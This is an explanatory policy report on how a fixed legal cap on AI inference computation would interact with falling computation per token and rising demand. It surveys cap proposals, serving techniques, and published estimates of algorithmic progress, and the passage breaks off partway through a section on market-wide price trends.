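# Falling cost per token and rising demand under a fixed AI inference cap

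## What is an AI inference cap, and what does it mean for one to bind?

An AI inference cap is a legal limit on the computation that people may use to run AI models. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer, code or a command to a robot. Training is the earlier, usually very large, computation that makes the model. Most rules and proposals about AI computation concern training. Two proposals published since 2025 would limit inference, one to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful and too fast, and the other to save electricity and help smaller companies compete.

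A cap set as an amount of computation stays fixed while models come to need less computation for a given task and people find more tasks for them. The cap could therefore have no noticeable effect in its first year and severely limit use by its fourth, or the reverse.

### Tokens, FLOP and FLOP/s

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, where parameters are the numbers set by training. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model that uses 500 billion parameters therefore needs about a trillion (10^12) FLOP per token.

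Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, calculate the inference compute for a model of that size. A question and answer totaling 750 tokens take about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, their figure for OpenAI, that is somewhat under 10^27 FLOP a year. This is probably a low estimate, because models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens per question.

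FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs, or could perform, each second. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, reaches at most about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A year has about 32 million seconds, so one H100 running at that speed all year would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

### What a cap can count

A government could limit installed capacity, in FLOP/s, or the operations that chips perform, in FLOP per year. Chips rarely run at full speed, because demand falls at night and processors wait for data from memory. Owners whose chips average 30 percent of their rated speed could double their output by reaching 60 percent, which a capacity limit would allow but an operations limit would not. However, inspectors can count chips, whereas counting operations requires a meter on every machine or some trust in the owners' logs. A capacity limit also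 covers inference only indirectly, since the same chips can often do both training and inference, and a company that trains less can run more inference.

One scheme for capping capacity is "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes. Countries agree to cap their production of computing hardware and robots, and companies bid for tradable permits to build them. A production cap slows the growth of the world's stock of chips, but the stock can still grow.

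The effect of a cap also depends on whose computation it counts. A worldwide cap sets one total for everybody, so once that total is reached, hospitals can use more only if someone else uses less. A limit on each AI system doesn't restrict the number of systems. A thousand systems running at 10^19 FLOP/s each would add up to 10^22 FLOP/s without any of them exceeding a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. More users make a worldwide cap more likely to bind, but they have that effect on a per-system limit only if the law treats a whole service, with all its customers, as one system.

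AI companies also run their own models to write code, test new versions and generate text for training the next model. Some of this use is hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces huge numbers of trial answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the answers is mechanically inference, but it happens inside a training run, so the rules for a cap that excludes training must specify whether those answers count. If a cap covers only the inference that companies sell, a developer short of allowance can still run its models for its own use as much as it likes.

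### When a cap binds

A cap binds when people would use more computation than it allows at prices that only cover cost. Suppose the cap is 100 units, and customers would use 80 at a price that just covers chips, power and buildings. The cap then has no effect. If demand at that same price grows to 150, use has to be cut by 50 units. If sellers can charge what they like, the price of a FLOP rises until buyers want only 100 units. The gap between that price and the cost is the scarcity price, which economists call the shadow price of the cap. If the law holds prices down, sellers have to ration computation through queues and usage limits.

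The scarcity price also measures how tightly a cap binds. When it is zero, the cap does not bind. If a FLOP sells for five times its cost, the cap prevents a lot of use that people would have paid for.

Europe's carbon market has operated under both a slack cap and a binding one. It opened in 2005 with a cap on emissions and tradable permits to emit. Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators at first handed out too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent since the market opened. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, perhaps more easily, because demand for AI is harder to forecast than demand for steel or electricity.

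### Aguirre's limit on each system

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building general AI that outthinks people, proposes hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI models. Its example limits are 10^27 FLOP in total to train a model and 10^20 FLOP/s to run it. The running limit equals the top speed of about 100,000 H100s and would allow something like 100 million tokens a second for the 500-billion-parameter model above.

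To apply a limit like this, a regulator has to know which computations belong to "a system". Aguirre traces every digital computation that could have changed a given output, including those used to train the model and to generate any AI-made data that went into it. The tracing stops where a person significantly changed the input. The total is the "output compute". The "inference compute rate" is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs. Training adds nothing to this rate, because both outputs share the same training. For a model running steadily, Aguirre takes the rate to be roughly the computing speed of the whole chip cluster running it.

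That approximation causes problems for a chat service. Bornstein and Bedi's figures for OpenAI imply an average load of about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly a quarter of Aguirre's limit. If the limit applies to the speed of the whole cluster, a popular service could break it just by gaining customers. But one customer's conversation normally has no effect on another's, so if the regulator traces causes as the definition requires, each conversation counts separately and ordinary chat stays far below 10^20 FLOP/s. Tracing causes seems closer to Aguirre's purpose of stopping any one AI from operating too quickly, but it would be much harder to check.

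The definition applies regardless of who receives the output, so a developer's internal use would count. Enforcement would rely partly on the hardware, since clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would agree limits with member states. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it judged this safe, with assurance at around the level of provable safety guarantees. He gives no timetable or formula. Better algorithms would let users do more with each FLOP, which users would welcome, but they would also make the cap less effective for a regulator trying to limit what AI can do.

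### An annual cap on deployment

Bornstein and Bedi want to cut energy use and let small, efficient companies earn money from their efficiency. They propose an annual cap on inference "for consumer use" and reject a cap on all AI computation as harsh and unrealistic. Paid access through a programming interface appears to count as consumer use. Training would not count, and as they word it, a developer's internal use would not either. The scheme covers companies that use more than a certain amount of computation, but the paper gives no number for that threshold or for the cap.

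Each company would receive free allowances in units of power. The regulator starts from the FLOP that the company has been using, O, perhaps as a two-year rolling average. It multiplies this by a benchmark, B, for the power needed per FLOP, and by an adjustment factor, C, which is normally 1. Dividing the result by the company's own power per FLOP, E, gives the FLOP it may run:

F = O × C × B / E

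If the benchmark is set at 90 percent of the industry average, a level that existing carbon markets use, a company of average efficiency could run 90 percent of its recent FLOP, while a company that needs half the benchmark power per FLOP could run double its recent FLOP. Companies may sell unused allowances or save them for later years.

The total permitted FLOP therefore changes with past use. It shrinks only while companies on the whole need more power per FLOP than the benchmark allows, and it rises if most of them need less. Bornstein and Bedi expect total FLOP to fall as the benchmark falls over time, but their formula does not guarantee this.

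The paper also includes a proof that the scheme reduces computation. In the model, a company chooses x, the number of FLOP to run. Its models' error shrinks as 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant, and each FLOP costs a. Without a cap, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With tradable allowances, each FLOP the company runs also uses up an allowance it could have sold at price b, so the real cost per FLOP rises to a + b and the best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k and a are both 1, an allowance price of 3 cuts x from 1 to 1/2.

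The algebra is right, but the proof assumes that b, the scarcity price, is above zero, which amounts to assuming that the cap binds. If a regulator issued more allowances than companies wanted, b would fall to zero and the amount of computation would not change, much as in the first years of the European carbon market.

### Limits on training

Christoph's own proposal for AI also resembles a carbon market, but it caps training, and running a finished model would need no permit. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, set a total amount of computation for them over some period, and issue tradable permits. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for each unit of computation, so the same number of permits would cover more computation as developers became safer. Christoph does not say how high the cap should be.

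The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, proposes much stricter limits on training than Aguirre does but deliberately leaves inference uncapped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from MIRI's governance team, would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

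The draft aims to preserve the economic value of existing models and does not ration their use. But Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. Unlike Aguirre, they would respond to better algorithms by restricting the research that produces them. Otherwise, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability would keep falling, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate they cite, until ordinary computers could train a dangerous one.

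### The law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no known law in force, or bill before a legislature, that would cap inference computation. Coverage outside the United States is thinner, so such a law or bill could exist there.

The bill that sounds closest to an inference cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines what the bill bans by ability. The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary contains no FLOP figure for training or inference. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.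 Companies would then need the department's approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The rules could conceivably include a computation limit, though nothing in the summary points to one.

A ban based on what AI can do can still restrict inference. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would forbid. If so, the bill would shut those models down entirely rather than ration their use. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

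Another Senate bill, S.2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket. That threshold applies to training. A separate Senate bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, would halt the construction or upgrading of new AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would hold back American capacity without limiting how many operations existing data centers could run.

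### The example cap

No government has set an inference cap, so the worked examples use a hypothetical one. It limits the number of operations performed worldwide to the amount of inference computation the world runs at the end of 2026. That amount is defined as 1. The cap covers all inference, including developers' own use, and stays at 1 until someone changes it. On its first day, the cap is just at the point of binding, or slightly past that point if chips are already scarce.

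A fixed cap could bind less over time, because each task needs less computation every year and the same FLOP can complete more tasks. But it could also bind more, because as AI gets cheaper and better, people may use it so much more that total demand for FLOP rises despite the savings per task.

Demand for inference computation is the number of tasks people want done times the FLOP each task takes. Cheaper chips don't change the FLOP per task, though they may well raise the number of tasks. Suppose demand starts out equal to the cap, and the average task then comes to need a tenth as much computation. If people want five times as many tasks, demand falls to half the cap, and the other half goes unused. If they want forty times as many, demand rises to four times the cap, which then prohibits three quarters of the computation people would buy at cost.

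## Which efficiency gains loosen a cap counted in FLOP?

From a fall in the price of AI output alone, a regulator cannot work out how much more output a FLOP cap will allow. The price of a token is the product of three quantities:

price per token = FLOP per token × hardware cost per FLOP × markup

The hardware cost per FLOP is the total cost of chips, power and buildings divided by the number of operations the chips actually perform. A chip that is idle half the time costs roughly twice as much per FLOP as one that runs constantly. The markup is the seller's price divided by the seller's cost.

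*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a rough example. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as the Chinese company Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs only about 3.75 times as much to serve per output token. The gap in FLOP could be different again, since the two companies may pay different amounts for computation.

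A cap on operations performed allows this many tokens:

tokens = cap / FLOP per token

Hardware cost and markup don't affect how many tokens a cap counted in FLOP allows. Under the example cap, halving the FLOP per token doubles the number of tokens the world can produce. Halving the cost of chips and power doesn't change that number, but it would make tokens sold at cost cheaper, so people would want more of them. That extra demand might cause a slack cap to bind, and would make an already binding cap bind more tightly.

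The computation for a whole task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. If each token takes the same number of FLOP, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering uses about ten times as much of the cap as one that writes 1,000.

### How a model serves a request

Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6 running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with fast links between them. Kimi's design is public, but the leading closed models may work differently. In the main example, a user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

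Kimi has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, the active parameters, for any one token. At two FLOP each, that comes to:

FLOP per token from parameters = 2 × active parameters = 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10^10

Attention adds to this. It is the step in which the model relates a token to the tokens before it, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token:

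FLOP per token from attention = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

Here d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and the value, and the context length is the number of tokens so far. The model repeats the comparison in several parallel "heads" in each layer. The parameter term is the same for every token, but the attention term grows with the context length.

Serving starts with prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in memory, in the KV cache. Thousands of tokens go through together, so the chips use each parameter they fetch from memory in thousands of calculations. For 100 users at once, Epoch AI's formulas give about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and only about 1 millisecond of moving data, so the speed of arithmetic limits prefill.

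The parameters account for about 0.7 of the 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user, and attention for the rest. Attention uses 8-bit numbers, which these chips process at half their 4-bit speed, so it adds only about a fifth to the FLOP count at this length. With 128,000 tokens of context, as in a long coding session, attention would take about three times as many FLOP as the parameters, and each token would need roughly three and a half times as much computation as in the short example.

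The model then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. At every step the rack rereads all the parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes, plus each user's cache. For 100 users and 1,000 output tokens each, reading takes about 920 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 30 to 50, depending on which of two figures in the article one uses. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory, therefore limits decoding, and the arithmetic units would be idle about 95 percent of the time.

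Operators fill some of that time by processing new users' prompts while the rack generates other users' answers. They also serve more users together, because reading the parameters once then produces a token for each user. By Epoch AI's formula, going from 100 users to about 870 raises a rack's output from roughly 110,000 tokens a second to 670,000, while the FLOP per token stay the same. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and adding users doesn't raise output. With 25,000-token prompts, the rack reaches that limit at 130 users.

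Real racks perform worse than these formulas predict. Epoch AI compared the formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and fitted an efficiency of 65 percent for arithmetic and 30 percent for memory bandwidth. With that correction and a further technique for faster decoding, the estimate for one rack is 400,000 output tokens a second.

### Techniques that save FLOP

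The most direct way to save FLOP is to use a smaller model. Halving the active parameters halves the parameter term. Developers can keep much of a large model's ability through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Producing those outputs is inference that counts toward the example cap, but the developer does it once and saves FLOP on every later request.

Kimi is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of parameters, called experts. A model that used all of its trillion parameters for every token would need 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, about 31 times Kimi's figure. The saving at fixed quality is smaller, because such a model would probably be more capable than Kimi. The technique also reduces FLOP more than it reduces the seller's costs. When many users share a rack, their tokens together need nearly all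 the experts, so the chips still have to read the full trillion parameters at each decoding step.

Sparse attention cuts the attention term by relating each new token to a limited selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. If the model selected 8,000 out of 128,000, the attention term would fall to a sixteenth, not counting the compute needed to select them. For a model like Kimi, that would cut the FLOP per token by about 70 percent in a very long session, but it would save nothing on a short question.

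Prompt caching matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and resend nearly the same long prompt at each step. If the operator keeps the KV cache between steps, the model only has to process what is new. *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a test built from recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For the last of the 20 requests in its example session, the model uses 234,900 cached tokens, processes 1,600 new prompt tokens and writes 390. Over the whole session, 92.6 percent of the prompt tokens come from the cache. Without it, the model would have to process about 13 times as many prompt tokens.

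The saving in FLOP is somewhat smaller than that, because new tokens still have to attend to the cached ones. Late in a session, this attention takes most of the computation for each new token. Caching is also already common, so a cap based on computation at the end of 2026 would already reflect much of its benefit.

### Techniques that save time or money but not FLOP

Serving more users together doesn't change the FLOP per token, and neither does most work on serving software. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes a recent example, in which the company used its own AI system to rewrite the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia B200 chips. In its own test, peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same type of chip. Most of the gain probably came from keeping the chips busier, and that part would let a company earn more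 from the hardware it owns without raising the number of tokens it can produce under a FLOP cap.

Speculative decoding increases the FLOP used per token. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping the ones that match what it would have written and discarding the rest. Suppose the main model evaluates five positions in a pass and three tokens survive. It reads its parameters once to produce three tokens instead of one, but it does the arithmetic for five, so each token takes about two thirds more FLOP. The draft model adds only a little to this. Epoch AI estimates that the technique triples decoding output for a given number of users and raises overall output by 1.6 to 2 times.

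Latent attention, which is built into Kimi, makes a similar trade. Ordinary attention stores a separate key and value for every head. Kimi stores one compressed list of numbers, the latent, from which the software can rebuild them. Rebuilding them for every new token would waste work, so during decoding the software makes its comparisons directly on the compressed lists. Each list has 512 numbers, compared with 128 in an ordinary key. The chips read far less from memory, but attention takes about four times as many FLOP as in an ordinary model of the same shape. Epoch AI says in a note that the true figure is closer to three, because part of the calculation stays uncompressed. With 8,000 tokens of context, that would raise the total FLOP per output token by roughly a third to a half. The increase applies only to writing output, because the software normally rebuilds the keys and values during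 prefill.

Engineers accept the extra operations because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. A binding cap on operations would reverse that incentive, since discarded tokens would use up part of the allowance and idle units would not. Companies could switch off speculative decoding and accept slower answers, or keep larger caches so that they reprocess less text. A cap based on the computation used in 2026 would therefore leave some slack that companies could recover without new inventions. How much is hard to say, but switching off speculative decoding would save operations only on output, and in Epoch AI's main example the model reads eight tokens for each one it writes.

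### Numerical precision

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths. Shorter numbers are less exact but take less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them each second. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers chips up to 2023, estimated that 16-bit arithmetic on specialized circuits ran about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Newer chips can use 4-bit numbers. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a B200 performs 9 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 a second on 16-bit numbers.

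Moving a model from 16 bits to 4 doesn't change how many multiplications and additions it needs, so it doesn't loosen a cap that counts every operation equally, although it makes tokens much cheaper. Like cheaper chips, lower precision then increases demand without changing supply under the cap. If such a cap binds, developers might even return to higher precision, since it would use no more of their allowance and could make the model slightly more accurate.

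A regulator could instead weight operations by the length of the numbers they use, so that a 16-bit operation counts as one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. If all of Kimi's 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token used 4-bit numbers, they would count as 1.6 × 10^10, and the same cap would allow four times as many tokens as counting every operation as one. Each step to shorter numbers would allow more tokens under this rule, though only a few steps remain below 4 bits.

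Weighting each operation by its number of bits makes some sense if the purpose of the cap is to save chips or electricity, because operations with fewer bits use less of both. If the purpose is to limit what AI can do, counting every operation equally seems better, since running a model at 4 bits saves chips and electricity without necessarily making the model less capable.

The law would also have to cover integer operations. Developers can run parts of a model in integer arithmetic, which a cap on floating-point operations alone would not count.

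### Installed capacity can do more each year

Better memory and fuller use of chips matter much more if the cap limits installed FLOP/s. Epoch AI published evidence on this in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The paper introduces an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips, as well as their FLOP/s. The index estimates how much of a fixed set of agent-type work each chip can do relative to Nvidia's GB300. These estimates come from a performance model, not from counts of tokens served in real data centers.

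Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports large differences between chips on the index. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100 but can do about 25 times as much agentic work. Even with the same type of processor, each chip in a linked group of 72 can do about 1.9 times as much work as a chip in a group of eight.

Li then combined the index with data on chip sales. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that agentic inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of installed FLOP/s could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agentic work at the end of the year as at the start. Better models contributed nothing to this figure, because the index holds the work fixed.

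A cap on installed 8-bit FLOP/s might not have loosened by the same 1.8 times. The world's stock of chips was growing quickly that year, so new chips soon made up a large part of it. Under a fixed cap, owners could add new chips only by retiring old ones. But they would have a strong reason to, since replacing H100s with GB300s with the same total FLOP/s would give them about ten times the capacity for agentic work.

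Nearly all of this is irrelevant to a cap on operations performed, because chips that wait less for data perform the same operations sooner. The exception is extra room for caches, because when memory fills up, operators have to discard caches and later process the same text again. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by two infrastructure companies, WEKA and Nebius, in which one eight-chip server handled 512 coding sessions for eight hours. With only the chips' own memory, 60 percent of the prefill work was repeat processing. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7 times. Removing all the repeated work would cut the FLOP per output token by at most a factor of 2.5, so at least part of the gain must have come from fuller use of the chips. The part that came from avoiding repeated work would loosen a cap on operations too.

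Operators can also get more from a chip by serving each user more slowly. Nexithon Technologies reports results that the industry group MLCommons published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. Handling five requests at a time, the system generated about 161 tokens a second for each user and 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, each user's speed fell to about a fifth, or 32 tokens a second, but total output rose about sixtyfold to nearly 49,000. Operators short of permitted capacity could make this change within days, without buying anything.

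### What 10^20 FLOP/s allows

Aguirre proposes limiting each AI system to 10^20 FLOP/s. At 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, a model like Kimi could process at most about 1.6 billion tokens a second under that limit. Attention lowers the maximum to about 1.3 billion with 8,000 tokens of context, and to under 400 million with 128,000. Most of the tokens processed are prompt tokens. If users send 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they get back, the model can generate about 140 million tokens a second.

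That result, 140 million tokens a second, assumes the limit applies to operations performed. If it applied to rated 4-bit speed instead, the same number would permit about 139 GB200 racks. At Epoch AI's corrected estimate of 400,000 tokens a second per rack, they would generate about 56 million tokens a second, or 40 percent as many. Better memory and software could in time raise that toward 140 million, but no further unless the FLOP per token also fell. Agentic work probably has more room to improve, since memory limits it more.

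### Chips, megawatts and tokens

A regulator could cap the number of chips instead of FLOP. Chips are easy to count, but such a cap loosens with almost every improvement in hardware. Performance per chip in 16-bit arithmetic has risen by 36 percent a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. At that rate, the same number of chips could perform about 3.4 times as many operations after four years, before any gain from memory or from using numbers with fewer bits. Counting in H100-equivalents would correct for the extra speed, but it would turn the rule into a cap on installed FLOP/s.

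A limit in megawatts would suit a government worried mainly about electricity, and power meters are simple. But the government would need some way to separate inference from training in the same building, and the limit would loosen as chips need less energy per operation. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the leading chips have improved by about that much annually, which compounds to 3.8 times over four years. Gains in tokens per megawatt can be much larger. Nvidia says the GB300 produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200, an improved H100, on one large DeepSeek model. This is a seller's figure for favorable conditions, so average gains are probably smaller.

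Savings in FLOP per token would not loosen a cap on tokens. But a token from a small model answering a short question may take a thousandth of the computation of one from a very large model in a long session, so companies would shift their allowance to the largest models they could afford to run. They could also redesign their tokens so that each holds more text.

Regulators would also have to decide which tokens count. Artificial Analysis's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a test of how many agents a system can serve, includes cached prompt tokens in its total for server output. For the last request in SemiAnalysis's illustrative session, that method gives about 237,000 tokens, while counting only tokens the model newly processed or wrote gives about 2,000.

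In the table below, "looser" means the same cap allows more AI work of a given quality, and "tighter" means it allows less. Progress that does neither can still make the cap bind if it lowers the cost of tokens and so raises demand.

| Kind of progress | FLOP performed | FLOP/s installed | Chips | Megawatts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP per token (smaller models, mixture of experts, sparse attention, prompt caching) | Looser | Looser | Looser | Looser | No change |
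| Fewer tokens per task | Looser | Looser | Looser | Looser | Looser |
| Cheaper chips or power | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| More FLOP/s per chip | No change | No change | Looser | Looser only if FLOP per watt also rise | No change |
| More FLOP per watt | No change | No change | No change | Looser | No change |
| Better memory and links between chips | Slightly looser, through less repeated work | Looser | Looser | Looser | No change |
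| Fuller use of chips (more users together, better software) | No change | Looser | Looser | Looser | No change |
| Speculative decoding, latent attention | Tighter | Looser | Looser | Looser | No change |
| Lower precision, if every operation counts as one | No change | Looser if the law rates chips at a fixed precision | Looser | Looser | No change |
| Lower precision, if operations count by their length in bits | Looser | Looser | Looser | Looser | No change |

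## How fast is the computation needed for a given task falling?

The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how many FLOP they use per token, so researchers mostly estimate the fall in computation from prices. They choose a level of ability, usually a score on a standard test, and track what it costs to reach that score as new models come out. Cheaper hardware and thinner markups also lower this cost, so researchers have to remove both effects before applying the result to a FLOP cap. Below, a fall of "3 times a year" means something costs a third as much after a year.

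### The price of a fixed test score

The widest range of estimates comes from Epoch AI, which compared models' token prices with their results on six tests. For each score, it selected the models that set a new low price for reaching that score and fitted a constant yearly rate of decline to their prices. The estimated declines range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell about 40-fold a year. GPT-4 scored 33 percent and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Phi 4, a small model released in December 2024, scored 53 percent at $0.12 per million tokens.

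The figure of 900 appears to come from matching GPT-4o's score on the same exam, and it is based on only four models released within seven months. The fitted price fell about 50-fold in that time, and would fall roughly 900-fold if the same pace continued for a full year. The slowest rate, 9-fold a year, is for matching a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test, and is based on 18 months of data. Epoch AI itself doubts that the fastest falls will last.

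Prices per token can also be misleading, because a reasoning model may be cheap per token but write ten times as many tokens. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a later study for Epoch AI, instead measures the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of math, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of about 13 a year.

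In one case from the study, the price fell far faster than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at 725-fold, which is more than 80-fold a year.

Roodman's estimate that AI becomes 13 times cheaper each year still includes cheaper hardware and lower markups. Roodman and Bye (2026) write in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the study, that AI's price has fallen six times faster than the price of computation. If they are comparing compound rates, computation became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Removing that effect leaves a price fall of about 8.5 times a year from better algorithms, fuller use of chips and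 lower markups together.

### Separating algorithms from hardware and markups

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) take this separation further in *The Price of Progress*. They first calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole test. The token counts, which include reasoning, came from Epoch AI. Archived pages from Artificial Analysis gave the lowest price at which anyone sold those tokens between April 2024 and November 2025. This produced 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems.

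They then dropped every model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. To the remaining models they fitted this equation:

ln(cost of the test) = b0 + b1 × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b2 × t

Here, s is the model's score as a fraction and t is time in years. The transformation of s gives more weight to gains near 100 percent, where each further point is harder to get. The coefficient b2 is the yearly change in the log of cost for models with the same score, so cost falls by a factor of e^(−b2) each year. The factor is 5.3 for GPQA Diamond and 11.7 for a set of competition math problems. For SWE-bench Verified it is 4.7, but the 90 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall in cost.

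To remove the effect of markups, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. The factors for these models are 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on math.

The last step removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues take from Rahman an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30 percent a year, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Dividing by it gives:

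algorithmic progress = 4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2 times a year on GPQA Diamond

The same division gives 3.3 on math, so Gundlach and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at a factor of around 3 a year. The 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8. According to the title of Rahman's article, performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, or a factor of 1.3. Using that factor would give 3.5 for GPQA Diamond.

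Comparing all models with the open-weight ones gives a rough breakdown of the fall in price. The three factors in each column multiply to the total.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition math |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner markups | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

In compound terms, algorithmic progress accounts for about 70 percent of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and about half of it on math. The math price fell more than twice as fast, apparently because sellers of closed models cut their markups. Lower markups would not allow any more work to be done under a FLOP cap.

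The result depends heavily on excluding the poor-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model, the price on GPQA Diamond falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year. That is less than the fall in hardware cost, so on this measure there was no algorithmic progress. They say that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed. Under a cap, the best-value models are probably the right ones to measure, since companies short of FLOP would have a strong reason to use them.

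Progress also varies with the difficulty of the task. The price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. New abilities tend to become cheaper very quickly, whereas simple tasks that small models could already do leave less room for improvement. A fixed cap would therefore become less restrictive faster for some uses than for others.

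Gundlach and colleagues describe the factor of 3 as a fall in the number of operations needed for a task, but they measure the price fall that remains after correcting for markups and hardware prices. Some of that remainder surely comes from busier chips and lower-precision arithmetic, which lower prices without reducing the number of operations. Mixtures of experts bias the estimate the other way, because they reduce operations by more than they reduce cost. On balance, 3 times a year is probably a bit high for the fall in FLOP, but no one has published the figures needed to correct it.

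A separate measurement also suggests a slower rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues of AI models running on local machines, which found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. Over two years, that is a factor of about 1.8 per year.

### Slower falls across the whole market

These studies follow the best deals. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, follows the whole market for text and code models, using about 21,000 list prices. Zhu combines 4,605 test scores into a single scale of ability and fits this equation:

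ln(price per token) = a + b × ability + effect of the month

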